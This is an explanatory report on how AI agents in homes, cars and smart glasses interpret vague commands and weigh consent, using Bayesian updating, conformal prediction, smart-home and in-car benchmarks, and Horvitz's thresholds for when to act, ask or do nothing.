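# How AI Agents in Homes, Cars and Wearables Clarify Intent and Get Consent Without a Conversation

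## Why an agent in a home, car or wearable cannot always ask

An ambient agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built into a home, a vehicle or a worn device that senses its surroundings and can act without anyone opening it like an app. Examples include a bedside clock that can switch off the heating and a car assistant that sets the route. People tend to instruct these agents while doing something else, in short phrases that leave out a lot. A chatbot can respond to a vague typed request by showing a question on the screen and waiting for an answer. In a moving car or a dark bedroom, a question may be dangerous or unwelcome, and sometimes nobody is there to answer it. The agent still has to work out what the person wants and whether it has permission to act.

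Researchers in human–computer interaction have long studied how people and software can share control of a task, which they call mixed-initiative interaction. Human-factors researchers have studied cases where automation surprised pilots and drivers. More recently, researchers have built and tested AI agents that ask a person a question or hand back a decision when they are unsure.

### What the products do in late 2026

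In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced new devices for its voice assistant, Alexa. One is Echo Time, a nightstand clock with a display and no camera. It runs Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on generative AI. The new Echo Dot speaker contains a smart-home hub, so a spoken request can control lights, door locks and thermostats without extra equipment. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that Amazon was adding a wallet for instant voice checkout on bookings. *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026) described an easier way to set up automations and a memory for details from earlier conversations.

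Households use these devices often, mostly for small tasks. Mai Maruyama, who heads Amazon's smart-home business in Japan, said at a press event in October that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions there within a year. According to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), Maruyama gave "Alexa, turn off the lights" as an example of what many families in Japan now say every day.

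Google's assistant Gemini began reaching cars that run Android Automotive, an operating system installed in the car itself, in June 2026, according to Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). In October, Google extended its Personal Intelligence feature to drivers, letting Gemini draw on their calendar, email, photos and maps. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a driver who says "Take me to my doctor's appointment." Gemini finds the address in a calendar invitation, calculates the route and starts navigation without asking the driver any questions. The feature came first to Android Auto, which puts a phone's software on the car's screen. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that cars with Google's software built in would follow "in the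 coming months."

The third case is Google's Intelligent Eyewear, a pair of glasses that became available for pre-order on November 12, 2026. *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) presents them as frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster with engineering by Samsung. The glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers, but no display. Through a paired phone, the wearer can send a text message or dim the living-room lights. In *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, Brown (2026) held an object in front of the camera and asked, "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?" Gemini answered that it did not know what Brown was looking at. Google's staff explained that Gemini uses the camera only when the wearer explicitly asks it to.

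### What a question costs

The interruption cost of a question is how much it distracts, delays, endangers or embarrasses the person being asked. It is usually close to zero for someone at a desk, but ambient agents work in places where it can be high and changes from one minute to the next.

Driving is the clearest example. Suppose the driver has two medical appointments and the car's assistant asks which one they mean. The driver has to listen, remember both options and choose one aloud. If that takes four seconds at 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 120 metres and may pass the exit. Showing the options on the dashboard screen saves the driver from remembering them but takes their eyes off the road. The same question might be harmless on an empty, straight road.

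Carmakers have added to the ambiguity that in-car agents must resolve by replacing physical controls with speech. *BMW Executive Just Explained Why Your Car Is Losing Its Buttons* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that BMW's iX3 replaces nearly all its physical buttons with touch and voice controls. A heater knob has one function and a driver can turn it by feel, whereas "Make it a bit warmer" could refer to the cabin, the seat or the steering wheel, and could come from the driver or a passenger.

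What a person is doing limits how they can answer an agent. A cook with dough on both hands can answer by voice but not by tapping a screen, and the reverse is true for someone brushing their teeth. According to Brown, wearers of Google's glasses stop Gemini by tapping, holding and swiping backward on the right stem. A cyclist would have to take a hand off the handlebar to do this.

Noise makes it hard for an agent and its user to hear each other. Amazon's new Echo Dot has a chip that filters out background sound, which should help the device pick up a voice over an extractor fan, but the chip doesn't help the person at the stove hear the device's question.

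The presence of other people can also make it hard to ask. If an agent in a car asks aloud, "Did you mean the dentist or the fertility clinic?", every passenger hears the options, which may be more than the driver wanted to share. Glasses with speakers close to the ear keep the question fairly private, but the wearer still has to answer out loud, in a meeting or on a train. Sleeping people are a harder case, because a question spoken at night wakes both people in the bed and may mostly disturb the one who gave no instruction.

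Some devices cannot hold a conversation even when the person is free to talk. A smart plug or a radiator valve has neither a screen nor a microphone, so another device has to ask any question about it, and that device may be in another room. On devices without a display, such as Google's glasses, the agent has to read out the options one at a time, and a list of six is already a nuisance. The person may also be out. If a home agent detects an open window and rain is on the way, it can easily message the owner's phone, but if the owner is in the cinema, the answer comes two hours later, after the carpet is wet.

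### Clarification and consent

Clarification means finding out which of several possible meanings an instruction has. Consent means permission for an action, given by someone affected by it who is entitled to give it. One person often supplies both. For example, somebody alone at home who says "turn up the music" has both named the action and permitted it. In a shared home or a full car, the person who gives the instruction may not be entitled to consent for everyone it affects.

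Even a clear order can affect someone who has not agreed to it. Amazon sells a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera, and the owner can use the Alexa app to look into the room while away. Suppose the owner asks to see the living room while a babysitter is sitting on the sofa, and nobody has told the babysitter that the speaker has a camera. The babysitter is a bystander, meaning a person whom the agent senses or affects but who does not operate it. Asking the owner which room or camera to use would not get the babysitter's consent.

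The driver with two medical appointments has the opposite problem. The driver is alone, wants directions and has every right to ask for them, but the agent does not know the destination. A prompt such as "Allow Gemini to start navigation?" would get an immediate yes, but the agent would still not know where to go.

The word "entitled" in the definition matters more in a home than on a phone, which usually has one owner. At the press event in Japan, another Amazon manager, Gianmaria Visconti, argued that everyone in a household, including children and grandparents, should be able to use AI by voice alone. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that a seven-year-old, a lodger and a dinner guest can all clearly tell the same speaker to "unlock the front door", even though not all of them are entitled to permit it.

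When Brown asked the glasses "what is this thing?", the meaning was plain enough, since a friend would have glanced at the object. But Gemini lacked permission to use the camera, and Google has decided that only an explicit request such as "look at this" gives it. Brown's second sentence therefore added consent, although the first reply made it sound as if the question had been unclear. Neither sentence established consent from other people in front of the lens. The glasses have a light that shows them when the wearer is recording, but they can see it without agreeing to be recorded.

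Designers of AI agents have begun to draw the same distinction. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta's AI research group, sets out six principles for what an agent should be able to do for its user. The first is that the agent should act within the permissions the user has granted. The second is that it should clarify and confirm the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome." *ADEPTS* also explains why users give ambiguous instructions. They may not realise they need to be specific, or may not know what the agent can do, and ordinary language is itself imprecise.

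The framework fits ambient agents only in part. Under its first principle, permission comes from the user. Other people are covered mainly by a separate principle on safety, which deals with harm and privacy. That would protect the babysitter from some things but would not give the babysitter a say. The rule for asking is also strict. Uncertainty could alter the outcome of nearly every household command, so an agent that followed the rule to the letter would ask questions constantly. D'Oro and colleagues soften the rule with a principle on personalization, which they define as working out what a user means automatically, without a conversation, so that the agent holds up a task only when strictly necessary. They do not say how strong the need must be when the question would wake somebody. Their example agents operate computers, write code, search the web or move about as humanoid robots,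 and for most of those the user is likely to be near a screen.

### "Turn it off"

Suppose two people are in bed at two in the morning, and one is asleep. An agent in a bedside clock controls a lamp, a heater and an air purifier, all of which are running. The clock has a microphone, a speaker and a small display, but no camera. The person who is awake mutters, "Turn it off."

"It" could be the lamp if the light is keeping the speaker awake, the heater if the room has become stuffy, or the purifier if the hum is annoying. Asking aloud ("The lamp, the heater or the purifier?") would take only a few seconds, but it might well wake the partner, and it would leave the speaker more awake. The clock could show the options silently on its display, but the speaker would have to be facing it with their eyes open.

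The possible mistakes also differ in how soon someone notices them. If the agent wrongly turns off the lamp, the speaker notices at once and says so. If it wrongly turns off the heater, nobody notices until the room is cold, perhaps around five. The purifier raises the other problem, which is consent. Suppose the sleeping partner has hay fever and set it to run all night. Then even a perfectly clear "turn off the air purifier" wouldn't settle whether the agent should do it, because the partner has a stake in the purifier and can't give an opinion while asleep.

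The agent can make two kinds of mistake. It can ask a needless question, one whose answer was already plain from the situation or would not have changed what the agent should do. Or it can take an unwanted action, one that the speaker did not mean or that somebody affected had not agreed to. A single needless question is usually the milder mistake, but such questions add up. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's essay on the assistants that now watch people's inboxes and calendars, argues that an assistant that prompts its users too often will annoy them until they turn it off. This is one observer's opinion about phone software, but it seems likely to hold at least as well for a bedside voice assistant.

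An agent that asks fewer needless questions tends to take more unwanted actions, and vice versa. Amazon's figure for Japan, 2.6 billion actions a year, can show the scale with some invented rates. If an agent always acted on its best guess and one guess in a thousand was wrong, it would take 2.6 million unwanted actions a year. If it checked first on one request in ten, it would ask 260 million questions, most of them needless. A real agent would do better by choosing which requests to check. Decision theory gives the probability of being right above which the agent should act, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would bother the person. In the bedroom, the agent could also do nothing. That would wake nobody, but the lamp would stay on after the person had asked for something to be turned off.

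## Working out what an unclear instruction means

"Turn it off" leaves out only the device, but other instructions leave out more. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated smart homes by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, lists six details that a household command can lack: the room, the device, the mode, the value, the duration and the time. "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", for example, lacks a duration. Some requests don't name an action. A person who says "The room is too dark" might want another lamp turned on, a lamp made brighter or the curtains opened.

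Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the home as well as the words. "Pick up the cup" is clear in a room with one cup but not in a room with three. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen instructions for robots, therefore defines an instruction as ambiguous if carrying it out in the robot's surroundings involves choosing between several options and a wrong choice could have undesirable results. A choice between two identical clean cups would not make an instruction ambiguous.

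An ambient agent can use different evidence for different gaps:

| What is missing | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which device | "Turn it off" | Which devices are on, which one changed last, which room the speaker is in |
| Which setting | "Make it a bit warmer", in a car | Cabin and seat temperatures, the control the person last used, the seat the voice came from |
| How much | "Dim the lights" | Present brightness, the level the person chose on earlier evenings |
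| For how long | "Keep it quiet, I'm on a call" | Whether the call has ended, its length in the calendar |
| Which place | "Take me to my appointment" | Time of day, the car's location, the calendar |
| Unstated limits | "Vacuum the living room" | Whether someone is asleep next door, what is standing on the floor |

Device states are often the strongest evidence of what an instruction means because they rule out some meanings. For example, nobody wants to turn off a lamp that is already off. A recent command can be just as helpful. If someone has just turned on a device in the entertainment room and adds "Turn on the speaker too", they probably mean the speaker in that room.

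An agent can resolve some ambiguities without evidence from the home. Ivanova and colleagues sort ambiguities by the knowledge needed to resolve them. A robot can use common sense to work out which appliance toasts bread, so it should not ask. It can use knowledge of safety to work out which plate can go in the microwave, but a needless question is more forgivable here because a mistake could do damage. Only the user knows which mug they would like, so the robot should ask. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers leave out what they expect a cooperative listener to fill in. However, always asking about preferences assumes that the robot has no history with the person. After a year in the same kitchen, it might have a good idea which mug to use.

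### Weighing the possible meanings

An agent can combine all this evidence with Bayes' rule. It lists the candidate meanings and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely that meaning was before the agent looked at the present situation. For each observation, it then estimates how likely that observation would be under each meaning. The rule is:

P(meaning given evidence) = P(evidence given meaning) × P(meaning) ÷ P(evidence)

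Dividing by P(evidence) only makes the results add up to 100%.

Suppose the lamp, heater and air purifier are all on in the bedroom at two in the morning. In this invented example, when people in the room have asked for something to be turned off after midnight, they have meant the lamp 60% of the time, the purifier 20%, the heater 15%, and something else, such as all three devices at once, 5%.

The agent first checks the room temperature, which is 23°C, three degrees warmer than usual. Suppose the room is this warm on 60% of the occasions when someone wants the heater off, but on only 20% of other occasions. The agent multiplies each device's starting probability by the matching percentage, which gives 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for the lamp, 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 for the heater, 0.04 for the purifier and 0.01 for everything else. These add up to 0.26, so the heater's probability rises from 15% to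 0.09 ÷ 0.26, or about 35%.

The agent then finds that the purifier's fan jumped to full speed twenty seconds before the person spoke. Suppose a jump like this comes before half of all commands about the purifier and 5% of other commands.

| Meaning | Prior | After the temperature | After the fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 60% | 46% | 19% |
| Heater | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Purifier | 20% | 15% | 65% |
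| Something else | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Two silent checks have moved the agent's best guess from the lamp to the purifier. Whether 65% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The agent also doesn't know whether the partner with hay fever would agree, because the 65% is only an estimate of what the speaker meant.

The calculation treats the two observations as independent once the meaning is fixed, which could be wrong. If warm air from the heater stirs up dust that makes the purifier speed up, the 5% figure for the heater is too low, and its final probability should be above 15%. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. An agent can estimate them for a lamp by counting past commands, but for an open-ended request it may have to rely on a language model's own confidence, which can be far too high.

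### Acting only when one meaning is left

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for using confidence scores that may be wrong. It compares them with past cases in which the right answer is known. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take spoken-style instructions, in a system called KnowNo. One of their examples is "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

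1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each letter a probability.
2. The researchers run the model on a calibration set of 400 cases for which they know the right answer. For each case they record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score marks a bad misjudgement.
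3. They choose a target success rate, written 1 − ε, and sort the scores from low to high. With N cases, they take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 cases and a target of 85%, this is the 341st score. They call it q̂.
4. In a new case, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

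Suppose a bedside agent used this method with the probabilities from the bedroom. If the 341st score were 0.78, the cut-off would be 22%. Only the purifier would pass, so the agent would turn it off. A target of 95% would use the 381st score. If that were 0.88, the cut-off would fall to 12%. The lamp and heater would then pass as well, so the agent would have to ask.

The method guarantees that the set contains the right option in at least a share 1 − ε of new cases. If the person who answers the questions always chooses correctly, the robot also picks the right step at least that often. Ren and colleagues tighten ε slightly so that this holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85%, the robot needed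 help in 67% of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2 model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot still met the target but needed help in 86% of cases.

These are high rates for a home, although the researchers chose many of the tasks for their ambiguity. Without help, PaLM 2's first choice was right only 62% of the time. The guarantee is also an average, so an agent could meet an 85% target while nearly always being right about lamps and often wrong about purifiers. The guarantee also relies on people answering accurately, which someone half-asleep may not do.

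The main assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases, or more exactly that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses the method to translate instructions into a formal language for robots. When the instructions were of a different type from those in the calibration set, the success rate was 79.5%, against a target of 95%. The paper suggests a more cautious variant of conformal prediction that would stay valid for moderately different cases.

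A household would struggle to supply its own calibration set. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting examples from its user at home, but they needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases. A manufacturer could pool cases from many homes, but the guarantee would then apply to the average home and might fail badly in an unusual one.

Ivanova and colleagues later found that KnowNo and two other conformal methods mostly asked about everything or about nothing, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. They tested the methods with four language models, the newest of them Llama 3, on pairs of instructions that differ only slightly, such as one that mentions "a ceramic mug" and one that mentions "a mug". Prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate predictions. If a model is equally confident about the clear and the ambiguous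 version, no cut-off can separate them. *CoFineLLM* (2025) therefore gives the model extra training that rewards small prediction sets, and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

### Guessing when a question was needed

More recent tests place AI agents in a simulated car or home and check whether they ask questions at the right moments. CAR-bench, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, gives an in-car assistant 58 tools and 19 policies to obey. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and the assistant should ask the user only if it can't resolve the ambiguity itself. According to *Policy as Code* (2026), the main score counts a task only if the assistant succeeds in all three attempts, which is a reasonable standard for something people use every day. But the user in these tasks is a language model communicating by text, so the tests can't measure how much a question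 would distract a real driver.

*SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks set in homes that range from small apartments with a handful of devices to one with 31 rooms and 135 devices. In 150 tasks, the request is ambiguous, and the agent must find a sensible action or ask for the missing detail. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and human reviewers checked them. A program checks the final state of the devices, including those the agent should have left alone, and GPT-5 judges whether each question was reasonable.

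The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In the direct version, a model received a full description of the home and had to answer in one step. In the interactive version, it received only a list of rooms and devices and had to look up the details. On ambiguous requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% in the direct version and 91.3% in the interactive one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 72.7% to 92.0%. Extra information can't explain the gain, since the direct version already included the state of every device. Perhaps looking up one device at a time helps a model focus on the relevant facts. The interactive version also let the models reply in ordinary language instead of a strict format.

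Larger homes made ambiguous requests harder for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2's interactive score fell from 98.7% in the small homes to 63.3% in the largest, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.3% in both.

For four models, *SMH-Bench* counts how often they confused acting with asking in the direct version, across all types of task:

| Model | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
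|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 85 |

The paper attributes such errors to a tendency to act on too little information. That fits Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often made the opposite mistake. Telling all three models to "ask more" would therefore help Claude Sonnet 4.6 but make the other two worse.

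The scoring also doesn't account for how disruptive a question is. When a user remarks that the living room is a little hot, the benchmark's reference answer asks whether to adjust the fan or the air conditioner. That question is sensible in the afternoon, but much less so when someone is asleep on the sofa.

### Limits that nobody mentions

An agent can pick the right device and still do the wrong thing, because people rarely state the limits they take for granted. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements of this kind, most involving a simulated iPhone and the devices connected to it. The models could look up settings but could not ask the user questions, because the researchers wanted to represent background tasks in which an interruption is unwelcome. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement for only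 48.3% of the requests, though it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per request.

In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture. Most models turned on captions on the phone, although the sound was coming from an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. One lookup would have revealed this. Models failed to check where the media was playing in 73% of the scenarios that used Apple's wireless streaming.

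Other failures concerned how long a change should last. A user who asks for fewer distractions "while I read" presumably wants the old settings back afterwards, but the models did not restore them in 58% of scenarios with temporary changes. A home agent making the same mistake would turn off the heating while someone airs the bedroom and never turn it on again. In 43% of the relevant scenarios, models also changed a setting for the whole phone, such as enlarging all text to make one map readable, when a narrower tool would have done.

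Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the 48.3% does not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. They acknowledge that privacy expectations differ between cultures, and that some scenarios may test knowledge of the iPhone more than understanding of people. Companies have since released stronger models, so the types of error are more informative than the scores.

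Longer reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 1.5 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's by 3.4. In successful attempts, the model checked the current settings before changing them, chose the narrowest change that would work, and then checked the result.

### What the home already shows

The way people have arranged their home can reveal some of these unstated limits. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who sends a household robot to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around this room for some time, so if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. Since it is intact, the robot can infer that she wants it to stay that way.

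Their algorithm uses the same logic as the bedroom calculation, but infers preferences instead of meanings. It simulates how Alice would have behaved under different possible preferences. For each set of preferences, the probability of finding the room in its present state is the total probability of all past action sequences that end in that state. The algorithm then searches for the preferences that best explain the present state.

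This works only for actions that would have left a trace. In the vase example, the robot learns little about whether Alice minds people walking on her carpets, because the room would look the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a pristine carpet that people could cross to get somewhere they want to go. The lack of footprints suggests that they have avoided it on purpose.

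Shah and colleagues also show how the method fails. When the vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross, finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot must also assume how long Alice has been active. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes collecting apples if she has just started, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had all day. The inferred preferences can also conflict with an instruction, because they usually favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually requires a change. The researchers added the two together with a weight, but suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

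The method was first tested in small grid worlds whose rules the robot knew in advance. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends it to more complex simulations, including a running cheetah. The paper concludes that using the state of the environment could greatly reduce the need for human guidance but can't replace it.

A bedroom purifier that has run every night for months is evidence that somebody wants it on, though it doesn't show who. A thermostat still at its factory setting is weaker evidence of what anyone wants, since nobody may ever have thought about it.

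### When habit misleads

The 60% prior for the lamp came from past nights in the same bedroom and may mix two people's habits. Suppose both residents give equally many vague commands at night. One means the lamp 90% of the time, the heater 4% and the purifier 3%. The other means the lamp 30% of the time, the heater 26% and the purifier 37%. The averages are the 60%, 15% and 20% that the agent started with, which don't match either resident's habits.

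With the same temperature and burst of fan speed, the most likely meaning now depends on who is speaking. It is still the lamp for the first resident, at 67%, but the purifier for the second, at 76%. An agent that can tell the two voices apart should keep a separate record for each, though this doesn't settle what to do when the residents want different things.

When a visitor sleeps in the room, the agent has no record of that person's habits, and the hosts' habits are a poor guide. The agent would do better to use figures from many households and accept that it is less certain. To do this, it has to recognize that the voice is unfamiliar, which is difficult when the speech is quiet and muffled by a pillow.

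Illness can reverse what a warm room suggests about an unclear instruction. On a normal night, a warm room makes it more likely that "Turn it off" refers to the heater. But someone with a chill may have turned the heater up on purpose, so the same 23°C makes the heater a less likely target. Correcting the prior would not be enough, because the link between temperature and meaning has also changed.

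An agent that relies on past behavior to interpret an instruction can be slow to adapt to a new routine. If a person has used the same instruction to mean the lamp for 200 nights and then starts to mean the purifier, the new meaning makes up less than 5% of the record after ten nights. Giving recent nights more weight helps the agent catch up, but it also gives one unusual week too much influence.

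Conformal prediction offers little protection here, because a calibration set from ordinary nights leaves out guests, illnesses and new routines. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how an agent would handle these cases. In one *SMH-Bench* task, the user says "Time to sleep" and the agent must recall that this person likes the humidity at 50% and a small indicator light off. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86% of such memory tasks in the interactive version. A model passes by applying the stored preference, so a high score doesn't show that it would hold back if a guest said the same words.

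## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

After two silent checks, the agent in the bedside clock puts the chance that "Turn it off" refers to the air purifier at 65%. Most people would let an agent pause a song with that much certainty, but few would let it unlock the front door. The agent also needs to know how good or bad each possible result would be before it chooses whether to act, ask or do nothing.

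In 1999, some researchers wanted software that would act for people unprompted, while others thought better buttons and menus would do more good. That year, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, argued for combining the two approaches and listed twelve principles for doing so. Several concern uncertainty. Software should weigh benefits against drawbacks before acting on a guess, consider where the person's attention is, ask about the uncertainties that matter most, and make its wrong guesses easy to dismiss.

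### Horvitz's rule

Let p be the probability that the person wants a certain action, given everything the agent has observed. Each combination of what the agent does and what the person wants gets a utility, a number for how good that result is. The expected utility of an option is its average utility, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

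EU(ask) = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

The agent picks the option with the highest value. On a graph with p along the bottom, each equation is a straight line. The line for acting rises with p, because acting is good when the person wants the action and bad when they don't. The line for doing nothing falls. Setting two of the equations equal gives the probability at which their lines cross:

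p* = L ÷ (L + G)

Here L is what the agent loses by taking the bolder of the two options when the person doesn't want the action, and G is what it gains by taking it when they do. If L is nine times G, p* is 90%.

The line for asking is usually flatter than the other two. A needless question does less harm than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance. If the line for asking is high enough, it lies above the other two in the middle of the graph, which creates two thresholds. The agent should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act without asking above the higher one, which is the action threshold.

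The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the person is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold. Both apply to a driver who is late and merging onto a motorway, so the agent would have to estimate which effect is larger.

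### LookOut

Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft's email software, Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier that the developers trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier then kept learning from what each user did. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

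In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended such partial help whenever the details are uncertain, so that the user does not have to undo a larger action that turns out to be wrong.

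An offer of help could also come too soon, while the user was still reading. Horvitz therefore measured how long several people looked at a message before they opened the scheduling function themselves. The delay followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with message length at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In one user's sample, messages were up to about 2,500 bytes long, or roughly 400 words, and delays lasted up to about ten seconds. LookOut used a standard version of this curve to time its offers. It could also learn a curve for each user, or wait for a fixed time the user had chosen.

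Horvitz does not report whether people worked better with LookOut than without it. LookOut's mistakes were minor compared with those an agent can make in a home or a car, since a calendar that opens at the wrong moment takes one click to close.

### The bedroom in numbers

Suppose first that the speaker is alone in the bedroom. The agent is deciding whether to turn off the purifier, and its designers have chosen these utilities:

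| | Speaker wants the purifier off | Speaker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it off | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 | 1 |

Compared with leaving the purifier alone, asking gains 0.65 if the speaker meant the purifier and loses 0.2 if they meant something else. The lower threshold, above which asking is better than doing nothing, is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.85, or 24%. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.15 if they meant the purifier and loses 0.8 if they didn't, so the action threshold is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 84%. At 65%, the agent should ask, because the probability is between the two thresholds.

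Now suppose the partner is asleep in the same bed, and the risk of waking them makes a question 0.3 worse in either case. Asking is now worth 0.55 or 0.5. It beats doing nothing only when p is above 59%, but acting beats asking whenever p is above 53%, so asking is never the best of the three. The agent needs only one threshold, 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%, above which acting beats doing nothing. At 65%, it should turn off the purifier without asking.

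Finally, suppose the speaker has asthma and would not notice a wrongly silenced purifier until they woke up wheezing. If that outcome has a utility of −4 instead of 0, asking becomes worthwhile again despite the sleeping partner.

| Situation | Do nothing | Ask | Act | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker alone | Below 24% | 24–84% | Above 84% | Ask |
| Partner asleep | Below 56% | Never | Above 56% | Act |
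| Partner asleep, mistake dangerous | Below 59% | 59–91% | Above 91% | Ask |

The agent's estimate of what the speaker meant is the same in all three rows, so an agent with a fixed rule such as "ask below 80%" would get the middle row wrong. In the middle row, the partner's presence lowers the agent's threshold for acting from 84% to 56%, even though the partner is the person most likely to object to losing the purifier.

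A fourth option, following Horvitz's advice to do less under uncertainty, is to turn the purifier down to its quietest setting. Suppose this is worth 0.8 if the speaker wanted it off and 0.6 if they didn't. With a 65% chance that they wanted it off, the expected utility is 0.73. With the partner asleep and no asthma, turning the purifier off is worth 0.65, asking 0.53 and doing nothing 0.48. Turning it down is therefore the best option, and it also leaves the partner with some clean air. Designers who compare only acting, asking and doing nothing can miss such options.

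### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's version treats asking a question as an option with a fixed utility. A more general method calculates that utility from what the agent could do with each answer. It uses the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work on statistics and decision theory in the 1950s and 1960s.

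The agent first calculates the expected utility of its best action given what it knows now. For each possible answer to its question, it then updates its probabilities and calculates the expected utility of the best action in that case. It averages these utilities, weighting each by how likely the answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the expected utility of acting now. If that value is larger than the interruption cost, the agent should ask.

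In the bedroom, the probability that the speaker means the purifier is 65%, and the probability for the lamp is 19%. The agent scores 1 for turning off the right device and 0 for a wrong one, so its best guess has an expected score of 0.65. Asking "Lamp, heater or purifier?" would raise this to 1 if the speaker always answered accurately, a gain of 0.35. The agent should ask if the disturbance subtracts 0.15 from the score, but it should turn off the purifier without asking if the disturbance subtracts 0.45 because the partner is asleep.

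The agent could ask "The purifier?" instead. A "yes" would confirm the device, but after a "no" the agent would guess the lamp and turn it off. It would be right 84% of the time, so this question is worth only 0.19. However, the user can answer in one word, and the shorter question is the better choice if its burden on the user is at least 0.16 lower than that of the longer one.

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value. If the lamp has two bulbs on one switch, asking which bulb is bothering the speaker would resolve a fifty-fifty uncertainty without changing what the agent does. An agent that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most will therefore ask some pointless questions.

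*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with language models. In one test, a model played a guessing game in which it had to identify either one of 100 animals or one of 15 illnesses. Identifying the animal earned 1 point and identifying the illness earned 10, while each question deducted the same number of points in both versions. In the paper's example, the model kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a method based on confidence alone had stopped. Across this game, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives' settings for each condition. The best confidence threshold was 90% when each question deducted 0.01 points but 50% when it deducted 0.10, so a threshold chosen for one situation would have worked less well in another.

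The two losses came when the penalty for asking a question was highest. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.10, the method scored 1.38 points, compared with 2.28 for a well-chosen confidence threshold. At 0.20, it lost 0.96 points on average, while an agent that never asked scored zero. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates of how much the answers would help were probably too high. Such overestimates matter for ambient agents, which often work where questions are burdensome.

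### Acting first and relying on correction

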